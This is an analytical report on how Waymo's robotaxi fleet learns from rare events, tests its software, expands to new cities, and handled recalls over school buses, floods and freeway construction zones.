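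How quickly this share shrinks depends on the shape of the tail. Suppose the frequency of the kind at rank *r* is *C* × *r*⁻ᵃ, where *C* is a constant and *a* is greater than 1. After *n* observations, the fleet will probably have seen the kinds with an expected count of at least one. These are the kinds up to about rank *R*, where *n* × *C* × *R*⁻ᵃ = 1, so *R* grows in proportion to *n*^(1/*a*). Adding up the frequencies of all the rarer kinds gives a total proportional to *R*^(1−*a*). Substituting for *R*,

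missing mass ∝ *n*^−(1 − 1/*a*)

If *a* is 1.5, the exponent is −1/3, and 1,000 times as much data cuts the missing mass only tenfold. The fleet in the example would need 10 million logged events to reduce its missing mass from 4.4% to 0.44%. By then it would have seen about 66,000 kinds of event.

The company would also have more new kinds of events to deal with across its fleet, even though each trip would be less likely to involve one. A fleet that drives 1,000 times as much, with a tenth of the chance that any given unusual event is new, meets 100 times as many new kinds each day.

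The value of *a* matters a great deal:

| Exponent *a* | Reduction in unseen share from 1,000 times the data | Data needed to cut the unseen share tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.9-fold | 100 billion times as much |
| 1.25 | 4-fold | 100,000 times |
| 1.5 | 10-fold | 1,000 times |
| 2 | 32-fold | 100 times |
| 3 | 100-fold | 32 times |

If each kind of event were half as common as the one before it, 1,000 times the data would cut the share of events that are of unseen kinds to about a thousandth. If the number of kinds were finite, the fleet would eventually see them all.

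The value 1.5 is an illustration, but an operator could estimate the exponent from its own logs. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) shows that for heavy tails like these, the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the number of kinds seen at all converges to a measure of how heavy the tail is, which is 1/*a* for the power law here. In the example, 440 of the 660 kinds seen were seen once, so the ratio is two-thirds and *a* is 1.5. The paper also shows that the ratio of the Good-Turing estimate to the true missing mass approaches 1 as observations accumulate.

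The calculation assumes that events are independent draws from a fixed mixture. Real events come in clusters. A single storm can produce a thousand reports of fallen branches, and a fleet learns far less from these than from a thousand unrelated events. The mixture also changes as new vehicles and habits appear on the road. The calculation treats all kinds of event as equally dangerous and assumes that one sighting is enough to learn from. If the system needed 1,000 examples of each kind, the share of events it could not handle would be about ten times as large for *a* = 1.5, although it would shrink at the same rate.

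### Responding well to something new

The power law doesn't account for generalisation, the ability to apply lessons from one event to others. A car that has learned to avoid a sofa in the road will probably avoid a wardrobe, and it can slow down for an object it doesn't recognise. Engineers who count sofas and wardrobes as separate kinds of event will overestimate how much the car has left to learn.

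If a system generalises well enough to respond correctly to 90% of the kinds of event it has never seen, the share of events it mishandles falls tenfold. With *a* = 1.5, achieving the same reduction through driving alone would take 1,000 times as much data. But if the 90% stays constant, further driving reduces the remaining share no faster than before. For that share to fall faster, the system has to get better at generalising as it gathers data.

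Waymo argues that its crash rates could not be so low unless its cars could handle the difficult situations people meet over a lifetime of driving. This argument is persuasive for hazards its fleet encounters regularly, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked car. It is weaker for hazards that arise once in a billion miles, because a fleet could mishandle every one and still have an excellent injury record.

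When a Waymo vehicle encounters something uncommon, it can also contact a human agent for information about its surroundings. This covers many unfamiliar events without any learning, provided that the car detects the problem and has time to wait for a reply.

### The curse of rarity

Even after a rare event has been recorded, it can be hard to learn from when it is surrounded by ordinary driving. Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, divide training examples into critical ones, which carry the useful signal, and ordinary ones, whose gradients average out to zero but still add noise. They distinguish this difficulty from the familiar problem that complicated settings have too many possible combinations to sample.

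Let *ρ* be the proportion of critical examples. Under Liu and Feng's assumptions, an estimate of the average gradient from all examples has at least 1/*ρ* times the variance of one from the critical examples alone. If one example in a million is critical, the developer needs about a million times as much data for the same precision.

One of these assumptions is that ordinary examples produce gradients as large as critical ones. Liu and Feng think this is most likely early in training, when the weights are still close to random. A model that already drives well should make few errors on ordinary roads and so produce less noise there, which would reduce the penalty.

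Training only on critical examples would avoid the noise, but somebody has to identify them. The model needs both crashes and near misses in which the car did the right thing. Even a recording of a crash may contain long stretches irrelevant to the crash.

### Testing the dangerous cases on purpose

Testers can save a great deal of driving with importance sampling, which means creating dangerous situations more often than they occur naturally and then correcting for the difference. Suppose another car cuts in sharply in one encounter out of 10,000, and the test car crashes in 1% of those cases. These crashes happen once per million encounters on average, so ordinary driving would need 10 million encounters to produce about ten. A tester who stages only sharp cut-ins gets about ten crashes from 1,000 trials, then multiplies the 1% crash rate by 1/10,000 to get the rate in ordinary driving.

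If a situation *x* has probability *P*(*x*) on the road and *Q*(*x*) in the test, each result from it gets the weight *P*(*x*)/*Q*(*x*). The weighted average then has the same expected value as the average from ordinary driving.

The method becomes unstable in complicated traffic. A long scenario involves many choices by many drivers, and its weight is the product of the ratios for all of them. If each altered choice increases the average squared weight by 20%, ten choices multiply it by about six and a hundred multiply it by about 83 million. A few trials with huge weights then dominate the estimate. As Liu and Feng explain, most such tests have therefore covered only short scenes with a handful of moving objects.

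In 2023, Feng, Liu and colleagues addressed this with a method called dense reinforcement learning. Simulated drivers around the test car learn when to do something dangerous and behave normally the rest of the time, so only a few ratios enter the weight. Their training leaves out the uneventful stretches. *Accurately Predicting Probabilities of Safety-Critical Rare Events for Intelligent Systems* (Bai, Yang, Feng and colleagues, 2024) describes a model trained to predict how likely a dangerous event is within a given time. Earlier predictors tended to be overcautious or to miss real danger, so the researchers increase the proportion of dangerous examples in stages.

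Testers can also get information from trials that do not end in a crash. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) uses a continuous measure of safety, such as the shortest time to a collision, and estimates the probability that this measure falls below a threshold in normal traffic. The paper rejects trying to prove that a car always behaves correctly, because nobody can fully define correct behaviour. For instance, a car might run a red light to escape an out-of-control truck.

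These methods all work best for dangers that the testers already know about. The tester in the example has to know that sharp cut-ins are dangerous and get the figure of one in 10,000 from real roads. If a test gives zero probability to something that happens on the road, no weighting can account for it. Importance sampling can therefore greatly reduce the mileage needed for proof without reducing the missing mass.

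Waymo has also tested its software on reconstructions of fatal crashes involving human drivers in Chandler, Arizona. In simulation, the software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are impressive, but they don't measure the risk of crashes that only a computer would have, because the sample contains none.

### Simulated miles

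Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) acknowledges that no fleet can find every unusual case on the road. The company has run tens of billions of simulated miles, in which other road users respond to what the car does instead of repeating recorded movements. These simulations can combine familiar elements in ways no car has yet encountered, so they cover some of the rare events that the fleet has not seen.

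The simulated distance exceeds RAND's 11 billion miles, but it counts as proof only to the extent that the simulated traffic behaves like real traffic. Liu and Feng point out that dangerous behaviour by other drivers may have a probability of around one in a million. An error of one in a million in the simulator's figure would therefore either double the simulated danger or eliminate it. The correct figure has to come from real driving, which requires some of the mileage that the simulator was supposed to save.

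### Events found at one site only

Pooling data from many cities helps most with events that happen in all of them. Waymo's 271.3 million miles include 92.1 million in Phoenix, 82.4 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67.1 million in Los Angeles, 21.1 million in Austin and 8.6 million in Atlanta. A hazard that arises once in 10 million miles everywhere would have appeared about 27 times, and every car could learn from those cases. If the same hazard existed only in Atlanta, the expected number of sightings would be 0.86, and there would be a 42% chance that no Waymo car had ever encountered it. The 263 million miles driven elsewhere would not change either figure. These miles also can't be used to judge how the cars handle heavy snow, since none of the five areas gets much of it.

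Local events limit what pooling can achieve. Suppose 10% of the events that would be new to a system trained in one city are of kinds found only there. With *a* = 1.5, pooling data from 1,000 similar cities cuts the other 90% tenfold, to 9%. The total falls to 19% of what it was, and adding more cities cannot bring it below 10%. Only experience in the city itself, or good generalisation from elsewhere, can reduce that 10%.

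Some local knowledge doesn't have to come from experience. Waymo makes detailed maps of a city before it offers rides there, so its cars can have an awkward junction mapped before they reach it. Engineers can also read the local traffic law. Maps and rules cover the permanent features of a place, but nobody can write down a rare local event until it has happened or someone has thought of it.

Rare events also make safety hard to prove. Waymo reports no crashes with serious injuries or deaths in 8.6 million miles in Atlanta. By the rule of three, the upper bound is 0.35 such crashes per million miles, which is above the area's human benchmark of 0.22. The Atlanta record alone is therefore too short to show that the cars cause fewer serious injuries there than human drivers do. In Austin, the fleet has driven more than twice as far without such a crash, which gives an upper bound of 0.14, below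 the benchmark of 0.17. The case for safety in Atlanta rests partly on results from other cities, so its strength depends on how closely those cities resemble Atlanta.

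## Robotaxis: from one test programme to many cities

A robotaxi company learns how similar two cities are by taking its cars from one to the other. Waymo has done this more often than any other American operator, using software that can be copied exactly. Its history therefore shows both how long it took to develop capable driving software and how long it takes to deploy that software in a new city.

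### Seventeen years of driving, most of it recent

Google started its self-driving car project, now Waymo, in 2009. By October 2018 its cars had driven 10 million miles on public roads in 25 cities and almost 7 billion in simulation, according to Waymo's *Where the next 10 million miles will take us*. Some were driving in part of Phoenix with nobody at the wheel, but only about 400 early riders could use the service. Waymo opened driverless rides to the Phoenix public in 2020. San Francisco followed in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2024, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo expands to Torrance, Manhattan Beach and other corners of L.A. County* (2026).

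Waymo does not disclose its exact fleet size, as Herger notes in *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (2026), so the later figures come from several sources. UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities* gives the ride count for May 2024, and Waymo published the figures for August 2025. Hong (2026), in *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*, quotes the company's February 2026 funding announcement and counts the cities open in October. The March figures come from a summary of Cheeky Pint's interview with Waymo's co-chief executive, *The 20-year journey to fully autonomous cars with Dmitri Dolgov of Waymo* (2026). Hindustan Times' *Waymo to roll out driverless vehicles in 4 new US cities* takes the May fleet size from federal safety filings. The number of cars in October comes from DiMauro's *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (2026), and the mileage for that month comes from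 Fraga's *Waymo supera 300 milhões de milhas autônomas, mas prejuízo dispara* (2026).

| Date | Cars | Rides a week | Driverless miles so far | Areas open to riders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | – | 50,000 | – | a few |
| August 2025 | – | hundreds of thousands | over 100 million | 5 |
| Early February 2026 | – | over 400,000 | – | 6 |
| March 2026 | about 3,000 | about 500,000 | – | 10 |
| May 2026 | about 4,000 | – | – | – |
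| October 2026 | about 4,000 | – | over 300 million | 15 |

About two-thirds of the driverless miles came in the last fourteen months of a seventeen-year project. Kothari recounts that the first 10 million miles of any kind took ten years and the next 10 million took one. At the 4 million miles a week reported for March 2026, the fleet drives 10 million miles in two and a half weeks.

Waymo still served 15 areas in December 2026, but without using freeways. California banned its cars from freeways in November, and the company suspended freeway rides elsewhere, according to SlashGear's *California Bans Waymo From Freeways As Mishaps Stack Up*. DiMauro reports a plan for 20,000 cars by the end of 2027. The present fleet drives about 50 million miles a quarter, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). Five times as many cars, each driving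 the same distance, would cover 250 million miles a quarter, nearly as many as Waymo had driven in total without a driver by June 2026.

### How one car's mistake changes the whole fleet

Waymo's cars send records of their driving to a central system, which trains one shared driver on the pooled data. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* describes this cycle. Unlike Waymo's cars, Hinton's digital agents average what they have learned.

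A model called the Critic scans the driving logs and flags any driving it rates as poor, from traffic violations to uncomfortable braking. Riders and residents also report problems. Other software sorts and labels the relevant recordings. For each flagged event, Waymo then generates a better response to use as a training example. If a car stopped too late behind a delivery van, for instance, the training example would show the same approach with earlier braking.

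Engineers train large "teacher" models, which are too big to run in a car, then train smaller "student" models to imitate them. They test the new driving software in a simulator where other road users react to it, and the Critic checks that the fault is gone. Waymo releases the new version only after its safety review finds no unreasonable risk.

Copying is the last step in this cycle and probably takes the least work. The earlier work depends much more on how many different faults turn up in the fleet than on how many cars it has. A correction for 4,000 cars takes about as much training and testing as one for 40, so the work per car falls as the fleet grows, but each correction still has to go through the same checks.

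Waymo builds the driver, the simulator and the Critic from a single underlying model, so all three may share a blind spot. If that model cannot distinguish a certain kind of roadworks from an open lane, the driver may enter the roadworks, the simulator may reproduce them badly, and the Critic may miss the error. Waymo recognises the general danger, warning that without a good critic the driver risks "grading its own homework". It also runs a separate validation layer in each car that checks every planned path against physical limits and traffic law. Complaints and crash reports provide a check that doesn't depend on any model.

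### Entering a new city

Waymo prepares a city by having people drive its cars around to map the streets. Engineers call the finished map a prior, meaning an expectation that the sensors can confirm or correct. Because the map already shows the lanes and signals, the car can devote more of its computing power to what has changed, such as a temporary stop sign. The map also helps when rain or darkness hides the road markings. This knowledge of the city is stored outside the model's weights, so Waymo can give it to every car there, but it is of no use in another city.

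The company then compares the driver's performance in the new city with a proven baseline, according to Waymo's *Safe, Routine, Ready*. Engineers use the comparison to find which local features cause trouble and refine the model where necessary. They validate the changes in simulation and on the road, where a trained specialist sits at the wheel during early testing. The improvements go into the regular software releases, so a change made after testing in Houston can reach the cars in Phoenix.

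After that, the specialist leaves the car. Waymo's employees ride first, followed by selected members of the public and then a growing number of customers. Meanwhile, the company hires a local team, talks to officials and residents, and arranges for someone to look after the cars. In Dallas it uses the car-rental company Avis for this, according to CBS News' *Waymo's driverless taxis are now available in Dallas*.

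The time this takes has fallen a great deal, although the available dates do not all mark the same stage:

| City | Starting point | First public driverless rides | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | Project begins, 2009 | 2020 | 11 years |
| San Francisco | Test driving under way by October 2018 | 2022 | over 3 years |
| Tampa | Plans announced, November 2025 | September 2026 | 9 months |
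| Dallas, Houston, San Antonio, Orlando | Driving with nobody at the wheel begins, late 2025 | February 2026 | about 3 months |
| Denver, San Diego, Tampa | Employee-only rides announced, July 2026 | September 2026 | about 8 weeks |

The fairest comparison is between San Francisco and Tampa, since both periods run from early preparation to public rides, although the true figure for San Francisco is longer because Waymo was testing there before October 2018. The eight weeks in the last row cover only the final stage. Waymo had already spent several months on mapping, training and local preparation in Denver, according to Hindustan Times. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) describes the September openings as gradual, with tens of thousands of people signed up for access.

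Between August 2025 and November 2026, Waymo went from 5 areas to 15, about one more every six weeks. Each city took longer than that to prepare, but the company prepared many at once. Expansion within a city it already serves can be faster still. *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Waymo made these additions within one week. For comparison, its whole Los Angeles area had been 210 square miles.

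These averages count only completed launches, so they make entry look quicker than it is. In August 2025 Waymo listed Washington, Miami and Dallas as places it would soon serve. It opened service in Miami and Dallas within about six months, but Washington was not among the 15 areas at the end of 2026.

Waymo says that the local differences its driver has to learn are "becoming fewer with every city". If so, local learning slows expansion but doesn't prevent it. The shorter preparation times fit this claim, but they could also be explained by Waymo hiring more people and becoming better organised. The company also chose favourable places, and its driver would have little to learn in a new city much like the earlier ones. Kara Kockelman, an engineer at the University of Texas, told Texas Public Radio's *Waymo and Tesla brought driverless cars to San Antonio in 2026* (2026) that Texas's permissive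 rules had attracted both Waymo and Tesla, and that mild weather may have helped.

Waymo offers no numbers with its claim. The useful figure for each new city would be the number, per 10,000 miles, of faults that Waymo had not already corrected elsewhere. A steady decline from one city to the next, including cities with snow, would be strong evidence for the claim. Denver should help test it, since Waymo chose the city partly to gain experience of cold weather.

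Waymo's cars still need human help, which is indirect evidence that their software has more to learn. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that cars in California stopped for help from remote staff 4.9 times per 1,000 miles, or about once every 200 miles, in both the second and third quarters of 2026. The rate did not fall even though the fleet drove 33.3 million miles there in the third quarter alone. However, two quarters are too few to show a trend, and cars may need help for many reasons besides an unfamiliar street.

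### What the long delay measures

The project began serving the public in Phoenix eleven years after it started. Not all of that time was spent on rare events, so eleven years is an overestimate of how long it takes to learn to drive.

Much of the delay came from immature learning methods. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* says the project began "well before the modern deep-learning revolution". Engineers built separate models to detect pedestrians, track cars and read traffic lights. In the Cheeky Pint interview, Dolgov says transformers (the network design behind modern language models) and greater computing power were critical to progress. He says Waymo made AI the core of the system only in its fifth generation, which allowed rapid expansion. A company starting today can use those methods from its first day.

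The small early fleet also slowed progress. Today's fleet could drive the first decade's 10 million miles in less than three weeks. But the early fleet was small partly because the software could not yet drive alone. A car that needs an employee at the wheel costs more to run than an ordinary taxi, so the company had little reason to build thousands of them.

Expensive sensors were another reason to keep the fleet small. The sixth generation of Waymo's equipment costs a fraction of what the fifth did, according to the summary of Dolgov's interview, and its software is largely the same. In *Q2 2026 earnings call*, Pichai (2026) says the first vehicle to carry the new equipment is the Ojai, a van that Waymo introduced to riders in 2026. Waymo therefore did not have to develop the driver's skill again for the new hardware, although it still had to design and buy that hardware.

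The law only partly explains when robotaxi services opened. Texas has allowed driverless cars since 2017, but Waymo did not open to the public in Austin until 2025. California's regulator approved service in San Diego in mid-August 2026. Public rides began there about two weeks later, at the same time as in Denver and Tampa, which did not need California's approval. The permit is therefore unlikely to have delayed San Diego by more than a few weeks. Permits may matter much more in places where service has not opened. Some San Diego officials want more power over where the cars go.

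Caution is harder to separate from the long tail, because a company waits when it does not know which situations its cars have yet to meet. Waymo's cars could drive without anyone at the wheel in part of Phoenix by 2018, but the public had to wait until 2020 to ride in them. The remaining reliability came slowly after the cars could handle ordinary driving. According to the summary, Dolgov's rule of thumb is that each further "nine" of reliability, such as the step from 99% to 99.9%, takes ten times as much effort as the last. That is milder than the 1,000-fold increase in data in the earlier power-law example, but still steep enough to explain a delay of several years.

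Once the driver was ready, money and vehicles limited Waymo's growth. The fleet stayed at about 4,000 cars between May and October 2026, even as the company added cities. Waymo raised $16 billion in February and borrowed another $5 billion in October. The Alphabet division that includes Waymo lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter on revenue of $372 million, according to Hong. Demand may also be a limit. Hubbard found that Waymo's cars drove 47.9% of their California miles without a rider that quarter, and suggests that the fleet may have grown faster than demand, although cars preparing for new areas could also explain some of the empty driving.

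Comparing Phoenix with Tampa gives a rough measure of how much time copying saved. Waymo took 132 months to reach the public in Phoenix, its first city, and about nine in Tampa, roughly 93% less. This figure overstates how much of driving is common to all cities, because the 132 months included inventing the methods, but it does describe what Waymo gained by being able to copy its driver.

### Tesla, Wayve and driving without detailed maps

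Tesla is the best comparison, because it has far more supervised driving data than Waymo. It sells cars with a driver-assistance system that customers must supervise, and it can use their driving to train its software. The system uses cameras but not lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. A single "end-to-end" network turns the images directly into steering commands. Tesla also doesn't use the detailed city maps that Waymo does.

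Despite all this data, Tesla trailed Waymo in driverless service. It began carrying robotaxi passengers in June 2025, with 10 to 12 cars and a human supervisor, five years after Waymo opened its driverless service in Phoenix. The comparison cannot isolate the value of the data, though, because the two companies also differ in sensors, software and willingness to take risks.

Tesla has expanded quickly since then. It had 42 autonomous vehicles registered in Texas in May 2026 and more than 1,500 in November, according to Texas Public Radio. Some of that increase may come from registering existing vehicles, because Texas only began requiring companies to register in 2026. Tesla launched in San Antonio on 9 November, but its robotaxis still operate only in Texas and Florida. Kothari considers Tesla's early growth substantially faster than Waymo's. Tesla says it reached 10 million autonomous miles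 in about a year and a half, though that total may include supervised driving, as Waymo's first 10 million did.

Tesla's pace of expansion supports the view that immature methods and a small fleet caused much of Waymo's delay. A later entrant with modern neural networks, cheaper sensors and its own car factories can expand faster once its software is good enough. Tesla's pace does not show that driving without maps makes it easier to enter a new city. The company took about 17 months to expand from Austin to San Antonio, some 80 miles away, and it may have spent that time improving its driving software rather than preparing for San Antonio.

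Wayve, a British company, focuses on driving software that can work in a new city without a detailed map. Axios groups it with Tesla and Waabi, whose developers say their end-to-end systems are capable of humanlike reasoning. If a network can work out the lanes and rules of an unfamiliar junction from what it sees, as a visiting motorist does, the company doesn't have to map each city and constantly update the maps. More of the skill is then in the network's weights, which the company can copy to cars in any city.

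Doing without maps would save less than it seems. Waymo's months in Denver included training, hiring and talks with residents as well as mapping. A company without maps still has to find out whether its driver handles the local roads safely, and it needs depots and often permits. It also has no map to rely on when the cameras cannot see the road markings. Driving well through a new city with a specialist at the wheel is good evidence of generalisation, but so are Waymo's tests before it removes the specialist.

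### Waymo's claim that nothing replaces driverless miles

In August 2026 Waymo drew ten lessons from its first 200 million driverless miles. Several defend choices that Tesla has rejected, such as combining cameras with lidar and radar, using detailed maps, and not relying on a single network that nobody can inspect. Others recommend fewer and larger models, simulated traffic that reacts to the car, a strong critic, a continuous cycle of learning from data, and formal safety review before any release. The last lesson is that "there is no substitute" for driving without a human in the car.

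Waymo says this is because a human supervisor may resolve unusual situations without noticing. If a supervisor brakes when a car edges too far into a junction, for example, the recording ends before it shows how the car would have got out of trouble. Many of the situations a driver faces also result from where it stops and how it turns, so recordings of people driving contain few examples of the awkward positions that the software's driving creates. Driverless miles include these cases, which are mostly missing from even a large number of supervised miles.

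This is a good reason to think driverless miles are more informative, but other experience can substitute for them. Before Waymo's cars first drove without anyone at the wheel, they had learned only from human driving, supervised tests and simulation, and this was enough for a part of Phoenix. Waymo says it relied heavily on manual driving data before its driverless mileage overtook its manual mileage. Every time it opens in another city, it relies on driverless miles from elsewhere in place of local ones it has not yet driven.

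Another of the ten lessons also weakens the claim. To interpret scenes far outside its driving system's usual training data, Waymo uses a vision-language model, which connects images with general knowledge and was trained with Google's Gemini. The model can suggest a different route when a vehicle is on fire ahead, even if the lane beside it is clear, or help interpret a police officer's hand signals at a crash. It is too slow to steer the car, so it only sends suggestions to the faster driving system. But its knowledge of fires and police officers came partly from material unrelated to Waymo's fleet, and for some rare events that knowledge can replace many miles of driving.

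Waymo has a commercial interest in the claim. It has driven much further without human drivers than its rivals, and investors valued it at $126 billion in February 2026. If regulators required long driverless experience before allowing a service to expand, newer companies would have to spend years catching up. Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, told Axios that the company wanted to counter the idea that AI offers a shortcut to safe self-driving. He said Waymo had tried purely end-to-end systems and found they did not meet its safety standard at the scale it operates at.

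Waymo's rivals Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are betting that better models need less experience of this kind, because a network that has learned enough about driving in general can reason its way through a situation it has never met. Axios considers the question unsettled, because rapid advances in AI could still open a faster path. Tesla's growth in 2026 shows that a latecomer can put more than a thousand driverless taxis into service without repeating Waymo's seventeen years of work. It will take far more miles to establish whether those taxis are as safe as Waymo's.

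## Robotaxis: school buses, floods and closed freeway lanes

Waymo's driverless cars passed 100 million miles in July 2025. Over the next sixteen months, some of them drove past school buses that were letting children on or off, into flooded streets, and into freeway lanes closed for construction. These hazards are ordinary, so they don't count toward missing mass, which measures never-seen events. In each case, every car in the fleet had the same fault. Waymo could change all the cars within two weeks of having an update ready, but similar incidents followed each time.

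Much of the detail comes from recall reports that Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator. A recall is a manufacturer's formal notice of a safety defect. Waymo owns all its cars and updates their software itself, so its recalled cars do not go to a garage, and the company may finish the update before filing the report.

### Stopped school buses

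On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta came out of a side street towards a school bus that had its red lights flashing and its stop arm extended. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, near children who were getting off, and down its other side. NHTSA opened an investigation in October. Because the fleet was driving about two million miles a week, the agency thought similar incidents had very likely already happened.

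In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traced the fault to a software release dated 20 August, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September. The cars already had a feature that stops them from obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. The new release changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. As a result, when a car had stopped for a school bus, the software sometimes calculated that the car was in the way and drove on while the bus's lights were still flashing.

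Engineers found the fault in October while investigating a rise in such incidents. Waymo released a fix ahead of its normal schedule and installed it on all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November. The company knew of 12 citations linked to the fault and no collisions. It decided to issue a recall on 2 December, a week after the head of NHTSA's defects office had asked about one in an email (Topka, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025).

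Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), a letter from the school district's lawyer dated 20 November, lists 19 times that Waymo cars had illegally passed school buses since the start of the school year. Five of these came after Waymo had assured the district on 5 November that software updates were in place. One car drove past a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. Some of the five cars may not yet have had the correction, because Waymo was still installing it. The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road when children travel to and from school, but the company refused.

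In early December the district lent Waymo a parking lot and seven buses from different manufacturers. Waymo brought two cars and collected data for four hours, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. A company spokesperson told The Independent that the data covered various light patterns and conditions. Two or three more passings followed, and the district's count reached 24 by mid-January. That made five passings in the eight weeks after the letter, which included the winter holidays. The rate was about 0.6 a week, compared with about 1.5 a week before the letter. The correction probably reduced the passings but did not end them.

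At least one of the later passings resulted from a remote worker's mistake, which correcting the August fault could not have prevented. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus picking up students in Austin. The car's software sent Waymo's remote staff a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. A worker in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. The National Transportation Safety Board gives this account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Five human drivers also passed the bus.

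In November 2026 NHTSA began to examine whether the recall had worked, because most of the incidents had happened after Waymo finished installing the fix. Waymo told Reuters that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. If the problem ended in March, Waymo took about six months from the first known event to solve it. However, part of the period without citations fell in the summer holidays, and not every violation leads to a citation.

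### Flooded roads

The flood recall began with an incident on 20 April 2026, in San Antonio according to Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*. An empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit, detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going. All 3,791 of Waymo's driverless cars had the same fault.

Waymo changed every car that day. It used weather controls and new map data to keep the cars off faster roads when and where flooding was likely, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). This reduced the danger but did not make any car better at dealing with water. Waymo was still developing a permanent remedy when it filed the recall on 6 May, and NHTSA told it to describe one in an amended report.

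This kind of restriction works only if someone can predict where and when water will collect, which depends on local drains, slopes and weather. In May, Waymo had to suspend service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

In November, several Waymo cars in San Francisco could not get through flooded streets during a storm and caused traffic jams (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). Waymo stopped the service for a day. The following week, after discussing the forecast with the mayor's office for several days, it stopped the service again before the rain arrived (Los Angeles Times, *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms*).

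These cars may not have had the same fault as the one in San Antonio, since getting stuck on a city street differs from failing to stop on a fast road. But seven months after the first event, Waymo still responded to serious flooding by taking its cars off the road. That was sensible, and the mayor was also urging residents to avoid unnecessary travel, but it means the fleet had not learned how to handle serious flooding.

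### Freeway construction zones

Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025 in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area. Its co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, called freeway driving "very easy to learn but very hard to master" (Baron, *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*).

The first reported incursions were in Phoenix, where one car on 11 April 2026 and five on 19 April drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving while it worked to make the cars better at recognising closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. The software had failed to recognise the construction zone, or had given too much priority to avoiding some other hazard. A passenger whose car drove through a construction zone that month told CBS News that it sped up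 while police chased it.

Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day and later recalled 3,871 cars. Between 16 and 29 June it installed software that was meant to recognise construction zones better, give them priority over other freeway hazards, and slow the car if it might already be inside one. The company also changed its procedures to keep cars out of planned closures and let remote staff help more. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo began returning to freeways on 25 June. *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (Holt, 2026) reported the return only on 29 July, perhaps because the first trips carried no passengers.

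By autumn, cars were entering closed lanes again. Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026) reports 11 cases from 1 October. On 6 November Waymo tightened its limits so that the cars would encounter fewer freeway closures, but three more cars drove into coned-off roadworks three days later.

On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". It cited three cars that had entered a closure on US 101 near Burlingame. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) dates this to 5 November, so it is unclear whether this is the incident that Infobae places on the 9th. The DMV also cited a car that tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were slowing the traffic behind them. It noted that the latest incidents happened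 despite an earlier restriction and after the corrections that followed the May incidents. The ban will last until Waymo shows that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and similar situations.

Waymo then suspended freeway rides everywhere it offered them, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin. On 19 November it filed two more recalls, which cover all 4,488 of its driverless cars, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). One concerns closed freeway lanes, and Waymo was still working on a remedy when it announced the recall. The other concerns police directing traffic by hand. A Waymo car had followed an officer's directions, but then something briefly blocked its view of the officer and a collision followed. Waymo had already completed its update for this problem on 6 November, according to The Straits Times'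 *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

### Why a correction can spread before anyone knows it works

In every case, installing the change took less time than finding out whether it was good enough.

| Fault | Cars affected | From first known event to start of the change | Time to reach every car | What happened afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School buses, 2025 | 3,067 | 44 days | 12 days | At least five more passings in Austin by mid-January |
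| Floods, April 2026 (restriction only) | 3,791 | same day | same day | Cars entered flooded streets in May and got stuck in November |
| Freeway construction, spring 2026 | 3,871 | 66 days | 13 days | 11 more incursions from 1 October |
| Closed freeway lanes, autumn 2026 | 4,488 | remedy still in development on 20 November | – | Freeway service suspended |

Waymo can change its whole fleet quickly, as it did with the flood restriction. The two software corrections took nearly two weeks to install because the company introduced them in stages. It has good reason to be careful, since the school-bus fault arrived in a software release and copying spread it as reliably as it later spread the correction.

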